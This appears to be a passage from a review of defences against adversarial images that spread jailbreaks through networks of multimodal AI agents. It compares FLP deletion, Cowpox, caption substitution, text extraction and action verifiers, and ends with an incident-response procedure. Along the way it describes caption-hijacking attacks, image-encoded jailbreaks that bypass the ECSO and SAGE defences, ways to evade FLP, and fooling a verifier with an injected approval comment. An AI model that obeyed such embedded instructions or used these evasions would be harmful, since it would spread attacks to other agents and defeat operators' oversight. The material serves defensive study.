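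Ma and colleagues tested the deletion step on 1,000 agents, of which 40% held two infectious images, 40% held one and 20% held none. FLP removed 97.7% of the infectious images and kept 80.6% of the harmless ones. That loss is about what the search itself should cause, since it would keep about 80% of harmless images if the infectious ones were at random positions and detection made no errors. Deleting the whole album of every flagged agent removed the threat about as well but lost many more harmless images. Deleting only the newer half of the album removed 51.7% of the infectious images.

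In the network tests, at most seven of the 128 agents (5.47%) ever showed symptoms, and four had received the image at the start. With most attack budgets, none did, because the agents deleted every copy before the first chat.

In a separate test of the detection step on 800 agents, FLP recognized 88% to 100% of infected agents and wrongly flagged 5.7% to 7.1% of healthy ones, depending on the attack. The paper says that 70% of the 800 agents carried the image, but its accuracy and precision figures fit 30%. In a healthy network of 128 agents, this error rate would mean about eight false alarms each time all agents ran the check, and each false alarm could make an agent lose some harmless pictures.

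The check also takes a lot of computation. A chat between two agents requires three model calls, for the plan, the question and the answer, so real chats average 1.5 calls per agent per round. Two simulated chats add six, making the total about five times as high, and searching an album adds more. Ma and colleagues report that four personas took twice as long as one and eight took four times as long, but eight found 99.6% of infected agents, compared with 90.8% for four. They suggest running the simulations while agents are idle.

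The paper argues that FLP is hard to evade because an infectious image has to make agents' behaviour repetitive to spread reliably. But an image that agents picked in only 30% of chats would still spread through ten-picture albums. Two simulated chats would then use the same picture about 14% of the time, only slightly more than the 10% expected in a healthy album where every picture is equally likely. Such an image would spread more slowly and might go unnoticed, especially if it caused no harmful text, and the paper reports no test against one.

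### Why the two papers disagree about Cowpox

Ma and colleagues also reran Cowpox and concluded that it often fails to prevent near-total infection. The table compares their results with the original ones for a budget of 16/255.

| Test | Carriers at the start | Infected at least once by round 24 | Highest share infected in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cowpox*, LLaVA-1.5 | 1 | 77% to 78% | 69% to 71% |
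| Ma and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | 4 | 87% | 41% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen2-VL | 4 | 100% | 83% |

The number of carriers at the start explains part of the gap. Carriers can increase by at most half per round, so starting with four instead of one puts the infection at least three rounds ahead. In the Cowpox experiments, which varied the starting number from 1 to 16, more initial carriers made the outbreak come earlier but hardly changed its peak. A lead of three or more rounds could account for the difference between 78% and 87% on LLaVA-1.5.

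It can't explain why the peak on that model was lower in the rerun. The developers measured a peak near 40% with 16 monitored agents, so the two set-ups may have differed in other ways. The result on Qwen2-VL is clearly worse, with 67% of agents still infected in round 24. Ma and colleagues also list InternVL2 and InstructBLIP, but the infection figures for those two models are identical throughout, which suggests a copying error.

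Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Cowpox acts only after harmful output has appeared, so it does badly when measured by the share of agents ever infected, including in its developers' own tests. FLP also runs on every agent, whereas Cowpox needs only a few. If four of 128 agents ran FLP, the other 124 could keep infecting each other. With ten-picture albums, at least 90% of agents would have to run FLP.

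FLP does preserve more variety in what agents talk about. Over 64 rounds with LLaVA-1.5 and a budget of 16/255, its retrieval variety matched that of an unattacked network, while Cowpox kept 42% and the undefended network 27%. FLP kept only 54% with InternVL2, though, so deletion can have side effects.

### Sending a description instead of the image

An agent that receives only a written description can't store or forward the pixels. If every agent sends text instead of images, an infectious image stays in the album where it arrived. The receiving agent loses whatever the description leaves out, which matters little if it needs the total on an invoice but a lot if it needs the layout of a web page.

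The description may still serve the attacker, because the model that writes it has to look at the image. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) describes an attack that changes 7 of the 577 patches into which a captioning model divides an image. The models then produced a caption of the attacker's choice in 94% to 96% of cases, including offensive text and slang meant to evade content filters. An attacker could use such a caption to pass an instruction to the next agent.

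The instruction keeps spreading only if each agent's model repeats it or acts on it. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe malicious influence that spreads like a virus through agents' messages, and some models in the *Mind Viruses* experiments passed on a harmful cause.

The operator can make this less likely by purifying the picture before the captioning model sees it, and by using a captioning model different from the agents' own. A fixed form is safer than a free-text caption. If the captioning model reduces an invoice to a supplier number, a date and an amount, and the software rejects anything else, the output can't carry an instruction.

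Switching to text can also disable existing safety checks. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested ECSO, a defence that captions an attached image and re-checks the request as text, against harmful requests disguised as programming tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 83% of these requests succeeded when sent as text alone, with or without ECSO. With an unrelated picture attached, ECSO cut the success rate to 10%. A blank white picture had nearly the same effect, so the check apparently depended on whether a picture was attached.

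An operator who replaces pictures with descriptions should therefore make sure the safety checks also run on plain text. Attaching a dummy picture to every message is not a solution, because it made the same model refuse 78% of harmless requests.

### Instructions that anyone can read

No pixel filter can reliably stop an instruction written legibly in an image. A purifier has to preserve visible content, and that includes the text of an instruction as well as the text of an address. An instruction such as "send this file to everyone" is dangerous because of its meaning, which a pixel filter doesn't evaluate.

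Instructions written plainly in pictures infected no agents in *Agent Smith*, but those agents ran a small model from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about newer models, which read text in pictures better. The risk also depends on how agents choose pictures, because a model that selects its own attachments can follow a written request to forward a picture, while a program that ranks an album by CLIP score can't.

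Defences that work on typed text may not work when the text is in an image. Zhang and colleagues also rewrote harmful requests as set-theory problems and tested SAGE, a defence placed in the model's system message. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, SAGE reduced the success rate of typed requests from 54% to 4%. When the same requests were shown as text in an image, the rate was 34% without SAGE and 33% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less vulnerable, with rates of 1% for typed requests and 3% for images when SAGE was active. These tests measured harmful answers and did not measure whether attacks spread between agents.

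One practical step is to extract any writing from the image and run the same checks on it as on a typed message. The agent's software should then label that writing as outside content, which the agent may report but not obey. Extraction can miss faint or distorted letters, so agents that can take serious actions need a further safeguard.

### Smaller albums and checks on actions

Smaller albums slowed the infection in *Agent Smith* but did not stop it, and they also affect how well other defences work. When albums in the Cowpox experiments were cut from 15 pictures to 5, fewer agents were infected at the same time, but more became infected at some point, because agents lost the cure sooner too. FLP worked slightly better with small albums because it had fewer pictures to search. An operator who shrinks agents' albums should therefore combine this with deletion rather than with a cure.

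Aichberger and colleagues propose a separate verifier that receives the user's request and the agent's next actions, but not the screenshot, so a malicious patch can't affect it through the pixels. If the user asked for a summary of recent posts and the next action opens a command window, the verifier can block it. They also suggest comparing actions with the current state of the task, but they haven't tested either idea.

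The attack can still reach the verifier, because a hijacked model writes the actions that the verifier reads. An attacker who controls that text word for word could add a comment claiming that the user had approved the command. The software should therefore pass the verifier only the command and its arguments. Some harmful actions will also look normal. For example, sharing a post fits a request to manage a social media account, even if the post contains the malicious patch.

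A verifier limits damage from commands, but it stops the spread only if it reviews the forwarding of pictures. In *Agent Smith*, the retrieval program sends pictures automatically, so the verifier would not review that step. Until better defences exist, Aichberger and colleagues advise people to avoid computer-operating agents or to run them in a virtual machine (an isolated simulated computer) that contains no sensitive data.

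The table suggests when each measure is worth adding to a purifier.

| Measure | Main cost | Worth adding when |
|---|---|---|
| Cowpox | Repetitive conversations, and most agents may misbehave before they recover | The operator controls few agents and brief misbehaviour does no lasting harm |
| FLP | About five times as many model calls, and some lost pictures | The operator controls at least 90% of agents and can replace lost pictures |
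| Descriptions instead of images | Lost visual detail | The next agent needs facts from the picture, not the picture itself |
| Smaller albums | Shorter visual memory | Agents rarely need old pictures |
| Action checks without the image | An extra text-only check per action, and some false alarms | Agents can run code, spend money or post publicly |

Action checks and fixed forms are sensible first choices for most operators, because they limit the harm from text attacks as well.

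### A suspected outbreak, step by step

Suppose a network has 128 agents, each with an album of ten pictures, and a purifier at every receiver. Two agents that have never worked together write the same strange command. One picture appears in the logs of 15 of the last 64 chats. The figures are invented, but the steps would come in the same order in a real case.

1. Stop forwarding. The operator turns off image transfer on every route, including shared folders and links, and suspends the agents' permission to run commands. This should not wait for proof. If carriers increase by half each round, a delay of five rounds multiplies them by more than seven. Agents can continue with tasks that need no pictures, but the operator should hold back messages that contain the strange command.

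2. Isolate the originals. Before deleting anything, the operator copies the albums, chat records and transfer logs to storage that no agent or retrieval encoder can read. The file as it first arrived is the most useful piece of evidence, because later copies have been through the purifier. If the purifier is random, those copies also differ in their bytes, so the operator has to search for similar-looking pictures instead of identical files. The logs may then lead back to the first sender. Zhou and colleagues distinguish attacking agents from harmless ones that an attack has converted. The operator should remove an attacking agent from the network, but can clean and keep a converted one.

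3. Clear the albums. For a confirmed outbreak, deleting every album is safer than a targeted search. If 60 agents each held one copy, a search that finds 97.7% of copies would leave one or two behind, enough to restart the spread. The operator also clears the chat histories and cached pictures, and removes the suspect file from any list of images that may skip purification. Agents can then get back pictures that entered the network before the outbreak, once the operator has checked and purified them again.

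4. Re-test the purifier. In an isolated copy of the network, the operator purifies the original and counts how often the retrieval program picks it. Suppose the result is 24% of plans, well above the 10% threshold. The operator strengthens the purifier until the rate is clearly below 10%, then repeats the test with versions of the image optimized against the new setting. If the rate was below 10% from the start, the purifier probably isn't at fault. The image may have used a route without a purifier, or the command may have spread as text.

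5. Resume in stages. A small group of agents starts exchanging pictures first, with action checks on and a limit on how often any one picture can travel. The operator watches retrieval counts as well as harmful output. If the fix had failed and the transmission rate were still 24%, a single remaining carrier in the full network would take about 37 rounds to become 13, by the spread equation. Ten quiet rounds are therefore not enough to declare the outbreak over. The operator should keep the isolated original and use it to test every later version of the purifier.
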